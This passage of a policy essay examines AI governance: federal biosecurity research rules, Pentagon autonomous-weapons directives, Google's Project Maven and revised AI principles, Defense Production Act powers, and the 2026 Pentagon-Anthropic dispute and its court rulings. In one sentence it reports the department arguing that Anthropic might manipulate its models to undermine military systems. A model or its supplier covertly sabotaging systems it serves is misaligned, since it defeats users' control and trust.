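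This policy contains much of what Baker wanted for AI: a flexible definition, a named person responsible for the classification, and something close to a burden of proof on the researcher. It also requires institutions to examine possible harm to society, the kind of effect IRBs are not allowed to consider. So the government does not object in principle to boards considering such effects, at least where it thinks the danger is great enough.

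Flexibility creates uncertainty about what the rule covers. ASPR, the federal preparedness agency, promotes the policy as "a single, clear standard" in its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. But according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), scientists gave it mixed reviews, and even some who favor tighter regulation fear that its vague wording will complicate the rules. Baker criticizes lists for being static and ethics codes for being vague, but fixing both problems at once may not be possible.

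Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees, and potentially dangerous research remains suspended until agencies have their guidance and review mechanisms in place. Similarly, in its *Request for Comment* (2026), the National Institutes of Health proposes a policy covering all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk work, to replace the DNA guidelines that grew out of the 1975 Asilomar meeting.

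The new policy helps little with AI, in either its reach or its treatment of software. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the U.S. government's rules, which leaves the same gap for companies. The policy prohibits purely computational research, including building models that design new biological agents, only if it involves a foreign entity of concern. The White House will convene a group to monitor that area.

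### From principles to procedure in defense and intelligence

The agencies Baker was addressing started to turn their principles into procedures. In June 2022 the Defense Department published a responsible AI strategy and "implementation pathway". It was mostly a plan for setting up a review system, and it gave particular offices tasks in areas such as governance, acquisition and training.

The Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in January 2023, is much closer to Baker's approval test. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must review any weapon that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, both before formal development and again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

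The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", so officials can adapt the standard to each weapon. But Baker expects people to define phrases like "appropriate human control" to suit themselves unless a code gives examples. The directive gives officials an occasion to apply the principle but few examples of how to do so.

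In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework covering AI in national security systems, including those of the intelligence agencies. Until then, those agencies had mainly relied on their 2020 principles and an accompanying list of questions. The framework banned some uses, such as removing human involvement from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It required risk assessments, realistic testing and human oversight for "high-impact" uses, which included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or law enforcement action. A system like the invented airport one could therefore have counted as high-impact. Of all these documents, the framework comes closest to what Baker asked for, because it sets specific duties for particular uses.

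Policy then shifted toward faster adoption. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of actions taken under Biden's revoked executive order on AI, which had called for the memorandum behind the framework. A year later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in an AI strategy memo to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. These terms were an issue in the department's later dispute with the AI company Anthropic. They prevent a supplier from using its own ethical policy to forbid something the law allows. Whether the department's own principles still restrain it may depend on its officials.

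The evidence that a procedure is still in force is strongest for the weapons directive. In July 2026, Tan argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the department's definitions, which implies that they still applied. It is less clear whether the 2022 pathway and the 2024 framework remain in force, so it is safer to treat both as designs to borrow from than as binding rules.

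The department is still writing procedures for AI. Its guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on September 8, 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). It is also working on a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If that command fields autonomous weapons in large numbers, officials will have to put many more of them through the directive's two reviews or use the waiver more often.

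## What companies owe national security, and how government can influence them

Baker treats corporate conduct as a security matter because private companies drive AI research and deployment, and much of the AI that defense officials review comes from companies that built it mainly for other customers. Where the law doesn't address an issue or government policy is unclear, companies' own policies may determine what happens. Baker suggests that, for AI, CSR (usually "corporate social responsibility") could also stand for "corporate security responsibility".

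Baker says a company might practice corporate social responsibility out of patriotism, market self-interest, altruism, or pressure from clients or employees. As an example of patriotism, he cites AT&T, which helped the government with electronic surveillance before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 set up a system of court orders. The example is more troubling than he suggests, because Congress passed that act after investigators found that agencies had spied on Americans without warrants. A company that helps out of patriotism may be helping with something the public later rejects.

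Executives also disagree about whose interests they should serve. On the shareholder view, which the economist Milton Friedman made famous in 1970, they should earn as much as they can for the owners while following society's rules. An executive who turns down a profitable military contract for reasons of conscience is spending other people's money, and so is an executive who accepts one that loses money out of patriotism. On the stakeholder view, a company also has duties to its employees, its customers and the communities where it works.

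Baker leans toward the stakeholder view and thinks executives have more discretion than observers assume. Directors must act with care and in good faith for the company, but its interests include its reputation and its ability to hire engineers, so directors can often defend either accepting or refusing national security work. The stakeholder view doesn't specify whose wishes should prevail when employees oppose a drone contract that shareholders want. Baker calls his version a public-private partnership, but he lists the participants as consumers, employees, shareholders and senior executives, and includes no one from the government.

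Baker wants each company to set up a process for answering the question "What does it mean to be an American corporation?", but he doesn't answer it himself. He says little about his four sore points between government and industry (uniformity in response, China and Russia, encryption, and privacy). He doesn't define "uniformity in response", but it probably concerns whether companies answer similar government requests in similar ways. On China, he asks whether American companies will supply AI expertise to authoritarian governments. His encryption example is the dispute over whether a court could make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. His list omits the limits a company sets on how the American military may use its product, although his main case study was about the military use of a company's work.

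### Project Maven

That case is Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to detect and track vehicles and other objects in drone video. Google worked on it, and more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work. They also wanted a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. Managers had assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories answered that once Google delivered the software, the military could easily use it for those tasks.

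Their letter argued on moral grounds that Google could not outsource responsibility for its technology, and on business grounds that the project would damage the brand and make hiring harder. The business argument probably had more force, since Google needed scarce AI engineers far more than it needed one modest contract.

In June 2018 Google told its staff it would not renew the contract. On June 7 it published AI principles that ruled out four kinds of application: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything that goes against international law and human rights. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training, so the employees did not get everything they had asked for.

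Baker's April 2021 text gets some of these facts wrong. He dates the employees' letter to August 2018, though his own endnote gives April 4, and he dates Google's principles to 2020. He also writes that Google canceled its participation, but the company let the contract expire. By his dates, the principles came two years after the protest and might have had little to do with it. In fact, Google published them about nine weeks after the letter became public, which makes Maven a much better example of employee pressure than his account suggests.

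Maven is a weaker example of influence over the government, because the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. When a customer has several suppliers, one company's refusal may only change who does the work.

### The government's levers

Government can also push in the other direction. Baker lists several ways in which it influences companies:

| Lever | How it works | Example |
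|---|---|---|
| Purchasing terms | The government sets conditions for what it buys | Standards in contracts for military hardware |
| Public pressure | Officials use their platform to criticize a company | The 2019 campaign against the Chinese company Huawei as a risk to 5G networks |
| Direct regulation | The law requires or forbids something | The federal ban on the pesticide DDT |
| Licensing and investment review | The government controls entry to the market | A federal committee that can bar a foreign investor or make it reduce a security risk |
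| Tax and loan incentives | The government makes a choice cheaper | A favorable loan for a domestic chip factory |
| Sanctions and export controls | The government threatens criminal penalties | Prosecution for dealing with a person the president has sanctioned |
| Liability | The law decides who can sue whom | Section 230, which shields social media companies from most suits over users' posts |
| Insurance | Premiums and exclusions make risky conduct expensive | A higher premium after lawsuits over a product |
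| Certification | The government sets a standard and certifies those who meet it | An AI certificate that a company can advertise |

The levers can work together, as when an insurer charges less for a certified product. Baker notes that purchasing terms influence only the companies that compete for government business. Companies therefore remain free to set their own policies, because they can sell to someone else.

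The Defense Production Act (DPA) comes closest to removing that freedom. Congress passed it in 1950, with steel and tanks in mind. In *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), his companion report, Baker explains what it could do for AI. The president can put government contracts ahead of a company's other orders, which the Defense Department does about 300,000 times a year. He can allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, a power that presidents have hardly used since the Korean War but that might reach cloud computing in a crisis. The act also authorizes loans, subsidies and guaranteed purchases. (In the brief Baker says it authorizes tax credits as well, but the companion report mentions none.)

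Baker thinks the power to survey industry, backed by subpoenas, could be just as important, because officials could use it to forecast AI breakthroughs. The Commerce Department's last published assessment of American AI was from 1994. President Biden later tried something similar with his 2023 executive order, which, as the Mercatus Center points out, relied on the DPA to require testing and reporting on AI models.

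It is unclear whether the government can make a company accept a new contract. The act requires "performance under contracts or orders", which implies that a contract already exists, but it also lets the president "require acceptance". Commerce Department rules require companies to accept new orders but seem to exempt orders for products a company doesn't supply. Liability is also unsettled. The act protects a company that breaks a commercial contract to fill a government order, but Baker reads it as giving no protection if the product then injures someone.

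Baker wanted Congress to resolve these questions before an emergency because he expected companies to sue under the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments. He also preferred that officials consult companies rather than compel them. He observed that officials often get what they need because a company knows the government has the power to compel it. His model was the Biden administration's work on COVID-19 vaccines, in which officials told industry early how they planned to use the Defense Production Act and worked with companies to determine what was needed.

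### Google revises its principles

On February 4, 2025, Google dropped the list of AI applications it would not pursue. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it no longer rules out weapons or surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together, including on national security. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

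Both sets of principles are reasonable answers to Baker's question about American corporations. Google's answer was mostly about restraint in 2018 and mostly about helping democracies compete in 2025. The company may have changed its mind in good faith, since rivals' military AI had advanced in the meantime. But because the limits were its own policy, Google could change them alone, and customers, employees or foreign governments that had relied on the 2018 list had no way to hold the company to it. The governance process Baker recommends would at least have made Google argue its case to employees and consumers first.

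### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer while maintaining two limits on its use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the military allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model, so the limits were purely contractual.

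In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the DPA to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

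Amodei refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon's best argument is that the government should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not a company's executives, and a commander who relies on a model in wartime needs to know that its supplier won't add conditions later. The government's lawyer told an appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the department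 also argued that Anthropic might manipulate its models to undermine military systems. The department denied wanting either forbidden use. Its spokesman, quoted by the radio station WFMD, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement.

Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" is too low a standard for a new technology. Amodei told the department that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and Anthropic is well placed to judge its own product's defects. He agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. According to Axios, Anthropic's lawyer argued at the hearing that a government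 that doesn't trust a model can choose not to buy it.

The Pentagon could address most of its concern about control by not buying Claude. If it wants suppliers that set no conditions, it has a good reason to choose a different one, but it needs a further reason to stop other contractors from using Claude in unrelated work. The threat to use the Defense Production Act is also hard to reconcile with the label, since using the Act implies that the company is essential to national security, while the label implies that it is a danger.

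The DPA threat raised the question Baker had wanted Congress to answer. The Pentagon could argue that it was demanding a product Anthropic already sold, while Anthropic could argue that Claude without the two limits was a service it had never supplied. No court had to decide between these arguments, because the government used the label instead of the DPA. Baker had also recommended patient consultation, but Hegseth issued a three-day ultimatum, and the threat didn't produce an agreement.

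### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had relied on two different supply chain statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it due process under the Fifth. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo, which officials produced after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier, as MeriTalk notes.

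The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on September 25 under the other statute. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within his authority, because balancing the risks of new technology was part of his job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

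The full court had not yet decided whether to do so when Morse (2026) predicted on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Congress may also step in. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes language in a defense bill that would bar the government from labeling a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

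Baker warned that companies that neglect social responsibility may face bad publicity, lawsuits and new regulation. He didn't discuss the possibility that a company would face government pressure for keeping its own policy, as Anthropic did. He also assumed that the government's purchasing power influences only companies that want its business. Hegseth tried to extend that influence, through his order, to Anthropic's dealings with every defense contractor, which would make refusing the government's terms much more expensive.

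Baker was right, though, to put uniformity in response on his list. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, as Fortune (2026) reports. A government can more easily resist one supplier's limits when competitors are ready to sell. Some OpenAI and Google employees departed from their employers' commercial interests and filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, in their personal capacities. In 2018, Google's employees had instead lobbied their own management.

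### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence," according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported that the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

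The accord comes closer to the uniformity Baker wanted than anything the companies had done separately, because competitors accept the same commitments on the same dates. Outside auditors could also make it harder for a company to quietly abandon a promise. But the companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first auditors may start work without knowing what they should measure. The commitments are voluntary, but a company that depends on federal contracts may find them hard to decline. Anthropic agreed to them while still fighting the government in court.
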